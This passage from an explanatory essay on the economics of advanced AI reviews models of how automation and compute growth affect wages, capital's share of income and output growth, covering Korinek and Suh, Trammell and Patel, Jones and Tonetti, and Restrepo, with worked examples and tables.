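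Y = A ÷ (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

as long as people do only the tasks that machines can't.

Whether they do depends on how thinly each input is spread. Each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) people. Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, if

K/Φ > L/(1 − Φ), or K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

If machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, the country needs more than four units of capital per person to keep people from having to compete with machines on automated tasks. The threshold rises to nine units at 90 per cent and 99 units at 99 per cent, and it is the same for any σ below 1. Below the threshold, some people have to do automated tasks, and their wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

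Capital (K) includes chips here, so the ratio that keeps wages from falling is capital per person. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to their starting point, in which machines do 61 per cent of tasks, and shows wages as a percentage of their level at that point.

| Tasks machines can do | Same capital | Twice the capital | Four times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100% | 146% | 181% |
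| 70% | 83% | 156% | 236% |
| 80% | 44% | 119% | 255% |
| 90% | 36% | 37% | 122% |

Across each row, more capital raises wages because the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. Down each column, automation raises wages at first if capital is plentiful, since machines that were of little use can take on new work, but eventually it crowds people into too few tasks and wages fall. In a more extreme example, with ten units of capital per person and σ = 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent.

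Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they work out who wins it in the long run. Suppose the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a constant rate and never reaches zero. With their parameters, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year, which gives three outcomes:

| Yearly shrinkage in tasks left to people | Long-run wages |
|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Grow at twice the rate of shrinkage |
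| Between 9% and 18% | Still grow, but more slowly the faster automation goes |
| Above 18% | Fall to the return on capital and stay there |

When shrinkage is 1 per cent a year, the assumed business-as-usual rate, wages grow by 2 per cent. Wages grow by 12 per cent when shrinkage is 12 per cent, but by only 6 per cent when it is 15 per cent.

These limits depend heavily on saving. Growth of 18 per cent requires people to save 56 per cent of output. If they saved a quarter, as in the Solow example, capital could grow by only 2.5 per cent a year under Korinek and Suh's equations, and wages would collapse whenever the tasks left to people shrank faster than that. The same pace of automation could raise wages if people saved much more.

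If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In the scenario with full automation after 20 years, wages grow a little and then collapse before the last task is automated. With full automation after five years, they collapse in about the third year. But a collapse can be temporary. In another scenario, AI rapidly takes over a large share of tasks and then progress slows. Wages fall to the return on capital, investment catches up, and wages start to grow again around the ninth year.

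Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If minerals or another fixed input earn 10 per cent of income, capital can't grow fast enough to keep labour scarce. Wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even with slow automation and an endless supply of human tasks. If machines also do research, the general level of technology rises, which raises the return on capital and therefore the floor for wages. Korinek and Suh consider both effects likely but do not combine them in one model.

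#### Chips that can do only one kind of work

The basic model lets owners move capital freely between tasks, but in practice they can't turn a warehouse into chips. Korinek and Suh therefore also consider capital that suits only particular tasks, with compute as the main example. Suppose a new AI model can settle insurance claims, but the insurers have no chips to run it. At first people keep settling claims. As insurers add chips, some of these people move to other jobs, where the added workers lower wages. Once no person settles claims, more chips make settling them cheaper without displacing anyone, so wages rise. Compute earns an unusually high return until owners have built enough of it.

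This account fits a time when chips are scarce and expensive. It also implies that a chip shortage delays both the fall in wages and the recovery. The model optimistically assumes that displaced claims handlers can do any remaining job. In a version with unequal skills, workers whose skills machines have matched earn only the return on capital, while a shrinking group with rarer skills earns more and more.

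Studies disagree about whether rich countries have already reached the point where more automation lowers wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the capital-to-labour ratio. If labour's actual share is higher than that, further automation raises wages while lowering the share. They estimate that this is true of all 12 industrialised countries they examined, and attribute 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. Korinek and Suh's starting values put the economy just past the wage peak, so any further automation lowers wages if capital is held fixed. Korinek and Suh chose those values to match a labour share of 66 per cent, while Autor and Kausik used data from 12 countries, so Autor and Kausik's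 estimate deserves more weight for the present. It is weaker evidence about automation on a scale that none of those countries has experienced.

### How quickly factories and robots could catch up

If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will grow tenfold in 2.4 years. The effect on wages depends largely on how long the rest of the capital stock takes to grow tenfold. *The AI industrial explosion* gives growth rates for a fully automated economy that already makes the right mix of goods, first with no obstacles and then with one obstacle after another. The table converts these rates into the time capital would need to grow tenfold.

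| What the calculation includes | Factories run present hours | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 3.8 years | 2.7 years |
| Cost of robots and compute | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 4.5 years | 3.3 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 5.1 years | 3.9 years |
| People consuming part of output | 10 years | 7.2 years |

Even the slowest of these is much faster than the recovery in the Solow example, because cheap robots do the building. But compute grows even faster at its present rate, so equipment per worker would probably fall in the first years after full automation.

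Changing the mix of goods the economy produces would take additional time. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 per cent of US output to 17 per cent, and construction from under 5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. Data centres would account for only 0.5 per cent, so an economy with plenty of chips would still have most of its building to do. *The AI industrial explosion* cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built in 168 days, as a sign of what is possible, though most factories take one to two years.

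The calculation also values robots' work at today's wages. At $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot working almost non-stop pays for itself in six weeks. If robots drove wages down to 6 per cent of their present level, as in the tenfold example with σ = 0.5, the robot would take nearly two years to pay for itself. The economy would still build robots, but investors would have less reason to hurry and would put more money into the machines that robots use.

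A later version of this case, AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI capable of all cognitive work could also do physical work, because the necessary machinery is relatively easy to build. If the step from cognitive to physical work takes ten years, chips will multiply the supply of office workers long before the supply of electricians grows in the same way, and the time needed to build a factory will depend on the electricians.

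Growth at these rates also requires someone to keep investing. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with the series' author, discusses why competition would make restraint unstable. The series gives an example of two equal countries that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

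The economist Brian Albrecht is more sceptical of the phrase "robots building robots". In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* he separates several things it could mean: machines need fewer people, avoid other shortages such as energy, become cheaper to make, or become easier for owners to move. Each would lead to more capital, but none guarantees that capital will grow without limit. The input-output tables cover part of his concern, since they include energy, materials and the cost of replacing worn-out machines. But they describe the first few doublings, and Albrecht's doubt is about what happens after many more.

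### When capital stops correcting its own abundance

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say they think this hasn't been true so far but probably will be in the future.

They argue that in the past, capital accumulation made labour more valuable. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so each new hammer earns less for its owner, and the owners of hammers compete for workers. In the CES example with σ = 0.5, doubling the capital stock raises wages by 44 per cent and cuts the total income of capital owners by 28 per cent. With σ = 2, the same doubling raises wages by 14 per cent and capital income by 61 per cent. If capital is a perfect substitute for labour, capital income doubles and wages don't change.

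Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robots to move the economy from the first case towards the last. Wages may still be high, but saving by the rich would no longer raise them or lower the return on wealth. Capital's share of income would then approach 100 per cent, and a person's income would depend on what they own. Wealth is much less equally distributed than income. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It is probably above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which is of little use in a robot factory.

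#### Estimates of σ

The historical evidence supports Trammell and Patel over Piketty. They cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues (2019) of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Oberfield and Raval (2021) reached a similar result from data on firms and industries. If a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1 per cent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent more efficient. Yet inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which also suggests that labour was the scarce input.

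These estimates are weaker evidence about AI because all the studies in the review date from 1961 to 2017, when machines needed people to run them. In Yango's model, AI capital raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is far above standard estimates, which Yango calls empirically implausible. But nobody could have measured that elasticity for machines that did not yet exist, and an AI claims handler is much more like a human one than a lathe is like a carpenter.

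The estimates also measure how easily equipment replaces labour, not how easily AI labour replaces human labour. Even if σ between equipment and labour stays at 0.5 permanently, it protects human wages only while labour is scarce. In the tenfold example, where there are nine AI workers for every person on the same jobs, the low σ drives the wage down to 6 per cent of its original level.

#### Albrecht's reply

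Albrecht accepts that capital's share may rise a lot, but argues that a rise to 60 or 80 per cent is very different from a rise to 100. He thinks labour's share can reach zero only if capital replaces labour perfectly, so that people have no comparative advantage in anything, or if σ is merely above 1 and capital grows without limit.

The second way requires the return on capital, however much of it there is, to stay above what savers demand, which is perhaps 3 to 5 per cent for waiting plus compensation for depreciation. In the CES example with σ = 2, the return never falls below a third of its starting level. If it starts at 6.7 per cent, as in the Solow example, the minimum is 2.2 per cent, which doesn't cover depreciation of 5 per cent, so accumulation would stop while labour still earned part of income.

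Albrecht adds that fast progress makes hardware obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30 per cent of its value a year, a rate that Trammell and Patel also cite for AI chips, investors need an annual return of about 33 per cent indefinitely. This part of the reply is less convincing, because obsolescence holds back accumulation much less than physical wear does.

His first point is stronger. Between today's economy and full automation there may be a long period in which capital replaces labour fairly easily but people still earn a good part of income. Such a period would also matter for tax policy. Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries. Albrecht answers that savers would then build up less capital, so part of the tax would fall on wages as long as workers still benefit from machines.

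In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises and calls it basic maths, but he doubts that people would still own the capital. If AI systems can own property and invest better than anyone else, they end up with most of it. If they can't, somebody still has to enforce human property rights in an economy that no longer needs human work. Trammell and Patel largely take those rights for granted.

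### Whether people could keep a share of income anyway

Trammell has since examined the best case against his own conclusion. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he considers goods that people want partly because a human provides them, such as concerts and football matches. Suppose a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human services L is

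u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But if everyone has one unit of human services and K keeps growing, another unit of machine-made goods soon adds almost no satisfaction. Because prices depend on how much the last unit adds, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from 9 per cent when K is 1 to 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. A mild preference for human services could therefore leave labour with nearly all income, even if robots could build every machine.

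Trammell doubts that this will happen. Other things will stay scarce too, including land, beautiful beaches and patented inventions. In some uses, such as warfare, people need more machines than their rivals have, so adding machines doesn't satisfy the demand. Human services also take up the customer's time. A free ticket to a mediocre play is worth nothing to somebody who would rather spend the evening on better entertainment, much of which machines may provide.

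He mainly argues that abundance leads people to invent new goods. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50 per cent of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20 per cent now because competitors brought out hundreds of other drinks rather than more of the same one. People in Mongolia came to spend their income on cars and telephones, though an economist there in the year 1000 could have predicted that they would tire of more horses and cheese and spend it on singers. Today the wages of everyone in US arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 per cent of GDP.

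Recent history gives this some support. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) notes that labour's share of US income has fallen markedly since the 1980s. Trammell cites Hubmer (2023), which found that richer people spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that new uses for capital outweighed this. AI has not visibly added to the decline so far. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, finds that labour's share, correctly measured, did not fall in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

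Trammell expects people's preference for human services to slow the decline in labour's share without reversing it. He makes no such prediction about wages. A singer whose fee doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold earns a much smaller share of total income but can still buy twice as much.

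## Whether total output keeps pace with compute

The world's stock of AI chips grew about 2.6-fold in the latest year, while US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a rate that computers have not changed so far. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

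Two recent models differ on whether total output will continue to keep pace with compute. In one, output is limited by the tasks that machines can't yet do, so extra compute adds less and less. In the other, AI eventually does every task that growth requires, and doubling compute then nearly doubles output.

### Production as a chain of tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which either people or machines can perform. Output is

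Y = [sum of a_i × Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done and a_i is its importance. Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, which is not the same as the σ between capital and labour in the last section. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. With any value below 1, every task is essential, and an endless supply of all the others can't make up for a shortage of one. They call the scarce tasks weak links.

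Nobody has measured this σ directly. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat these as an upper limit because they also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti also point out that computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, because the price of computing power fell faster than its quantity grew. If computers could easily replace other inputs, the share should have risen. The series ends before most of the recent spending on AI chips, so it is weak evidence about AI itself.

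### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti use the model to explain growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more capital and more labour don't account for. In US private business it averaged 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. They divide it into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

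The baseline, which covers general improvements and people getting better at the tasks they still do, was about −0.1 per cent a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital earned 35 per cent of income, so the faster improvement of machines added 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 percentage points a year. Nearly all the growth therefore came from machines improving at the tasks they had taken over.

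In this accounting, replacing people with machines adds nothing on the day it happens. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk €20 to sort a batch of claims, and switches to a machine as soon as the machine can do it for €20. The switch itself saves nothing. But if the machine then improves by 3.6 per cent a year, the same batch costs €14 ten years later, while a clerk would still cost about €20.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950, when machines did about a third of tasks. Machines keep improving at those tasks but never take on new ones. Their work becomes so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, and further improvement adds little to growth. In this case, 87 per cent of the productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened.

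The direction of the result is more believable than any of the specific numbers. The weakest part of the calculation is the measure of automation. To estimate how many tasks machines did in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and say which ones machines had taken over. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines' advantage over people could be as small as 0.1 points a year. The headline result has also changed. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft attributed essentially all growth since 1950 to automation, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half.

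### Why infinite software adds 2 per cent

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output. Suppose AI made it unlimited and free. With σ = 1/2, the production function becomes

1/Y = a_1/Y_1 + a_2/Y_2,

where Y_1 is software and Y_2 is everything else. In a competitive economy, software's share of income, s, equals its share of the right-hand side. If software becomes infinite, the first term vanishes and the right-hand side shrinks to (1 − s)/Y. New output is therefore

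Y × 1/(1 − s).

With s = 0.02, output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 per cent. This is the same arithmetic as the upper limit in Amdahl's law, with shares of income in place of shares of working time. For any σ below 1, the gain is

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level when some tasks become unlimited and everything else stays the same.

| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
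|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The middle row assumes that half of all labour income pays for cognitive work. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives the same 19 per cent gain but describes cognitive work as half of all economic inputs. The formula would give a 35 per cent gain for half of all inputs, so the post's "half" probably refers to labour alone.

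The calculation treats these gains as arriving all at once and leaves out the additional machines a richer country would build and the additional discoveries it would make. It is also very sensitive to σ once the automated tasks earn a large share of income. But it explains why a very large advance in one occupation can barely raise GDP, and why most of the possible gain arrives only when few weak links are left.

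### Slow acceleration, then possibly an explosion

For longer forecasts, Jones and Tonetti let machines help to produce ideas. More output pays for more research, which improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They measure the strength of this loop with a number Φ, the growth in output per person that eventually follows from each 1 per cent of growth in total output. If the population grows at rate n, growth per person settles where

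growth = Φ × (growth + n), so growth = Φ × n/(1 − Φ).

The estimate of Φ from data on private business as a whole is 0.95. At that value, with population growth of 1 per cent, output per person would eventually grow by 19 per cent a year, though it would take a very long time to reach that rate. The estimate from data on the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster, is about 2. When Φ is above 1, the formula has no valid solution because growth keeps accelerating.

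The dividing line is close to the central estimate. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation,

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1 − σ))/3,

where x is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. For private business x is 1.7, which gives about 1. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same approximation would give 1.3, and even a continuation of past automation would eventually end in an explosion.

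Jones's slides of May 2026 contain the most recent results. If AI continues past patterns, income per person is 4 per cent above its old trend in 2040 and 15 per cent above it in 2060. The January draft put the 2060 figure at 19 per cent, and the March version put it at 13 per cent. If instead machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040, and income per person is 3.2 times its old trend in 2040 and 23.5 times in 2050. This faster scenario already has growth at 4.7 per cent in 2020, more than twice the actual trend, so its dates are probably too early even if the pattern is right.

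In the very long run, growth and the split of income between labour and capital depend on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year, and nearly all income goes to labour. If machines can do everything, growth explodes and nearly all income goes to capital. In an intermediate case, people's tasks dwindle without ever disappearing, and capital's share stays near 38 per cent. If past patterns continue, the three paths will be almost impossible to tell apart for the next 75 years, so income data from the coming decades would be a poor guide to which one the economy is on.

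### When compute can do every task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the case that Jones and Tonetti reach last. He assumes that compute grows without limit and that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute. Some work may still take so much compute that people keep doing it.

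Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, if output is to grow without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount and limited in value while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests that the arts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary, though the boundary depends on what people come to want.

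AI must eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind while compute expanded all the others, that work would become more and more valuable. The cost of doing it with compute is finite, so its value would eventually exceed that cost, and chip owners would switch some of their chips to it. People may remain the only ones doing supplementary work if its value stays too low to justify the compute.

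Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output rises in a straight line with compute. The proof is short if all work is of this kind. Let L_i be the people doing task i, Q_i the compute assigned to it, and α_i the compute needed to match one person. The amount of the task that gets done is

X_i = L_i + Q_i/α_i.

Multiplying by α_i converts everything into compute:

α_i × X_i = Q_i + α_i × L_i.

Each person on task i therefore counts as α_i extra units of compute. Adding up all the tasks gives a single pool,

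E = Q + sum of α_i × L_i,

which the economy can divide among tasks as it likes. Under constant returns to scale, doubling the pool allows twice as much of every task, and so twice the output. Therefore

Y = A × E,

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. People add the most by doing the tasks that would take the most compute to replace. A worker on task i saves α_i units of compute and so earns A × α_i. If compute keeps expanding while the number of people stays fixed, labour's share of income falls towards zero, although the wage doesn't.

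### A two-task economy

Suppose output is √(X_1 × X_2), where X_1 and X_2 are the amounts done of two tasks. Matching one person takes 1 unit of compute on the first task and 4 on the second. The country has ten people, who can do either task.

Without compute, five people do each task. Output is √(5 × 5) = 5, and each person earns 0.5. With 100 units of compute, all ten people move to the second task, where they save 4 units each. The pool is 100 + 40 = 140, and the economy does best by spending half on each task. That pays for 70 units of the first task and 70/4 = 17.5 of the second, so

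output = √(70 × 17.5) = 35.

Output per unit of compute, A, is 35/140, or 0.25. The wage is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the ten workers together earn 10 of the 35 units of output.

| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 40 | 20 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 35 | 1 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 260 | 1 | 4% |

Between 10 and 40 units, compute does only the first task and people do only the second, so each makes the other more valuable and the wage rises. After 40 units, compute also starts doing the second task, and the wage stops rising at 1. Doubling compute from 1,000 to 2,000 units would raise output from 260 to 510 and leave the wage at 1.

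A wage tied to the compute AI needs to do the same work doesn't necessarily fall when AI becomes more efficient. In this example, the wage is half the square root of the ratio of the compute needed for the second task to the compute needed for the first. If better algorithms halved both amounts, output would rise but the wage would stay at 1. If they reduced the compute needed for the second task to that of the first, the wage would fall to 0.5, because there would no longer be a task at which people were relatively hard to replace.

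### Two paths to full automation

Restrepo describes two extreme paths from today's economy to this one. In the first, the know-how arrives early but chips are scarce. AI first takes over the tasks that need the least compute, then the others as the stock of chips grows. Wages for each skill change gradually, and total wages rise throughout. The table above shows such a path.

On the other path, chips are plentiful but algorithms are the bottleneck, so AI takes over each task as soon as anyone works out how to automate it. Suppose the two-task economy has 1,000 units of compute but AI can do only the first task. The ten people all do the second, output is √(1,000 × 10) = 100, and each person earns 5. When AI becomes able to do the second task, output jumps to 260 and the wage drops from 5 to 1. Both paths end at the same wage, but on this one people first earn a large premium and then lose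 it all at once.

The real transition will probably mix the two. Chips are scarce in 2026, which fits the gradual path. But AI still can't do some tasks, such as household repairs, however many chips a company owns, and workers who do them could see the sharper rise and fall.

### Compute that does science

In an extension of the model, Restrepo lets AI do scientific work as well. Discoveries make all production more efficient, but they get harder to find as knowledge grows. A number β measures how quickly they get harder. In the long run,

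growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β).

With β = 2 and compute growing by 10 per cent a year, output grows by 15 per cent a year if the economy divides its compute between production and science. Output would grow by 10 per cent if all the compute went to production, and by 5 per cent if it all went to science. Dividing the compute gives the fastest growth because each discovery makes every chip in production more useful.

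Restrepo concludes that AGI doesn't by itself cause explosive growth, because output can't accelerate unless compute does. This result follows from his model's assumption that the growth of compute is given. If people instead spent a fixed share of output on chips, at a fixed price, each discovery would raise output per chip and therefore the growth rate of the chip stock, so growth would keep speeding up, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's chip economy.

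### What the straight line leaves out

In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept the general approach but question several of its assumptions, including one about whether AI must be able to do everything. They argue that compute can't replace athletes, because spectators value human struggle. But they think this matters little for growth, and propose a looser definition of AGI in which AI needs to do only a set of tasks that is enough, by itself, to let output expand indefinitely.

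Their doubts about constant returns are more serious. For Restrepo's result to hold, AI would have to replace rare minerals, space and energy as well as labour. People's wants also change as they get richer, so an economy that makes twice as much of everything may not leave them twice as well off.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than in a world without AI, because some of them could always set up a zone without it and produce what they did before. He acknowledges that if land and energy are scarce, the zone would have to compete with data centres for both. He replies that AI would help to expand the supply of such inputs, and that wages and income from land together would still rise. Workers who own no land could still lose, however, because wages alone might fall.

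If land and energy earn 10 per cent of income and the rest of the economy follows Restrepo's model, a tenfold increase in the pool of compute and labour raises output 7.9-fold and lowers the wage by 21 per cent.

Thompson and colleagues also point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Today's economy is somewhere in between, and workers could lose from the remaining move to full automation. In the two-task economy, for example, the wage of 1 under full automation is twice what people earn without AI, but only a fifth of what they earn when AI has plenty of compute and can do just one of the two tasks.

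Another objection is that compute may not keep growing. Thompson and colleagues show that annual gains in the speed of ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent around 2000 to 4 per cent in 2015–18. Gains in AI chips have held up much better, and recent growth in the chip stock shows little sign of stalling. But more of that growth now has to come from spending. If AI remains more expensive than people for many tasks, investors may stop buying chips long before AI does all the bottleneck work. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people could remain better value than computer vision for decades at some tasks it can already do, even if its costs halved every year.

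Output and compute could also end up growing at similar rates if compute growth slows, since spending on chips can't outgrow the economy forever.

### If physical work stays expensive

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines. For example, a computer can do advanced mathematics but has difficulty folding laundry. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this to Restrepo's model by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones, with physical tasks taking far more compute.

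If machines can never do some essential physical task, output grows more slowly than compute. Suppose output is the square root of cognitive work times physical work, and only people can do the physical part. Doubling compute then raises output by 41 per cent, and labour keeps half of income however much compute there is. If machines can do the physical work but it is expensive, output lags behind compute only temporarily, and labour's share eventually falls to zero, as Restrepo predicts.

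Bara gives an example in which AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The 92-year figure depends on a unit error. Bara starts the example with 10^22 operations per year, but estimates the world's AI capacity in 2025 at 10^22 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^29 per year. Bara also assumes a workforce of only 500,000 people.

Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10^21 operations, which allows a rough correction. If the world's 3.6 billion workers each did 2,000 hours of physical work a year, matching them would take about 7 × 10^33 operations a year, or 23,000 times the 2025 capacity. Compute would reach that level in 50 years if it grew by 22 per cent a year, as Bara assumes, or in between ten and eleven years at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. Neither estimate includes the time needed to build the robots, and the number of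 operations in an hour of physical work is a guess with a range of several orders of magnitude.

The next table shows how much output would rise under different assumptions if compute increased tenfold. Except in the first row, AI already does all cognitive work.

| Assumption | Output after a tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Computers keep their present tasks and 3% of income, σ = 0.3 | 1.01 times |
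| People do all physical work, half of income at the start, σ = 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| People do all physical work, half of income, σ = 1 | 3.2 times |
| AI does everything, but land and energy earn 10% of income | Up to 7.9 times |
| AI does everything and nothing else is scarce | Up to 10 times |

The last two rows apply when human labour is a small part of the pool. In the second row, output can at most double, however much compute grows.

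### How soon the last tasks go

Jones and Tonetti's model and Restrepo's have more in common than their conclusions suggest. If machines take over every task in Jones and Tonetti's model, output becomes proportional to capital, the same linear relationship as in Restrepo's. As long as AI lacks one essential skill in Restrepo's model, the scarcity of people with that skill limits output and earns them a premium, much as in Jones and Tonetti's. The models differ mostly in how long the last tasks will take to automate.

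Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, as they have for most of the period since 1950, it would take nearly 150 years to bring that share down to 1 per cent. At the computer industry's rate of about 4 per cent, it would take around 75 years. In the simulations, the rate starts at these figures and rises over time.

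Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, argues that Jones's growth projections are far too low. It forecasts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. It also reports that a newer version of Jones's model sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.2, which makes weak links a greater obstacle. But a low σ protects human labour only until machines can do the scarce tasks, so the post concentrates on when that will happen. Some weak links, such as energy, would remain after automation, but most would not be human.

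For the share of tasks not done by machines to fall from 19 per cent in 2023 to 1 per cent in 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year. No industry in Jones and Tonetti's data has come close to that rate. The blog post responds that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what general-purpose AI can do, and that the length of software tasks AI can complete has grown very quickly. The criticism of the data is fair, but the argument about physical work is much weaker, because the post mostly asserts that the trend in software will also hold for robots.

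Jones himself, however, gives examples of AI changing work slowly. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Self-driving cars are still spreading slowly, more than 20 years after driverless vehicles raced across a desert in 2005. Jones takes these delays as a reason to expect a transition of about 30 years rather than five, but he doesn't think they make the eventual effect small.

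Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different objection, that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In Jones and Tonetti's version, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies have a strong reason to aim research at whichever task limits their output, because that research is the most profitable. Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows through investment, and letting AI change research productivity.

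Directed research could matter a great deal, though past inventors had the same incentive, and the historical rate of automation already includes its effects. Digital workers would change the results less than Coey implies. In the model, machines can already replace people perfectly at any task the machines can do, so a new kind of machine worker helps only if it can do tasks that existing machines can't. Coey concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

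Jones and Tonetti have not published a direct reply to either critic, but Jones has since worked on a model with much faster automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses the same kind of task model with σ = 0.5 and compares three speeds of change up to 2030.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
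|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 per cent a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. All three scenarios include weak links, so their results differ mainly because they assume different levels of AI adoption and capability. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Most forecasters seem to expect something towards the slower end. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, the median respondent in every group expects annual growth of 2.5 per cent, despite also expecting large advances in AI by 2030.

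Korinek and colleagues' model can't show whether output would eventually keep pace with compute, because it combines chips with all other capital and ends in 2030. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so physical labour remains scarce. In the extreme scenario, wages end up 11.5 per cent lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34 per cent higher in all other jobs, such as construction and electrical work.

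## How far extra AI researchers speed up AI research

AI research feeds back on itself more directly than any other use of AI labour, such as handling claims. If an AI researcher finds a method that halves the compute needed for a job, the company gets more work from every chip it owns, including the chips that run its AI researchers. It can then run more of them, and they may find still better methods. Algorithms have already been improving roughly sixfold a year, mostly through human effort, and extra AI researchers might speed this up without any new chips.

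### Chips for researchers and chips for experiments

AI researchers need compute both to run and to do their experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about a tenth went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research.

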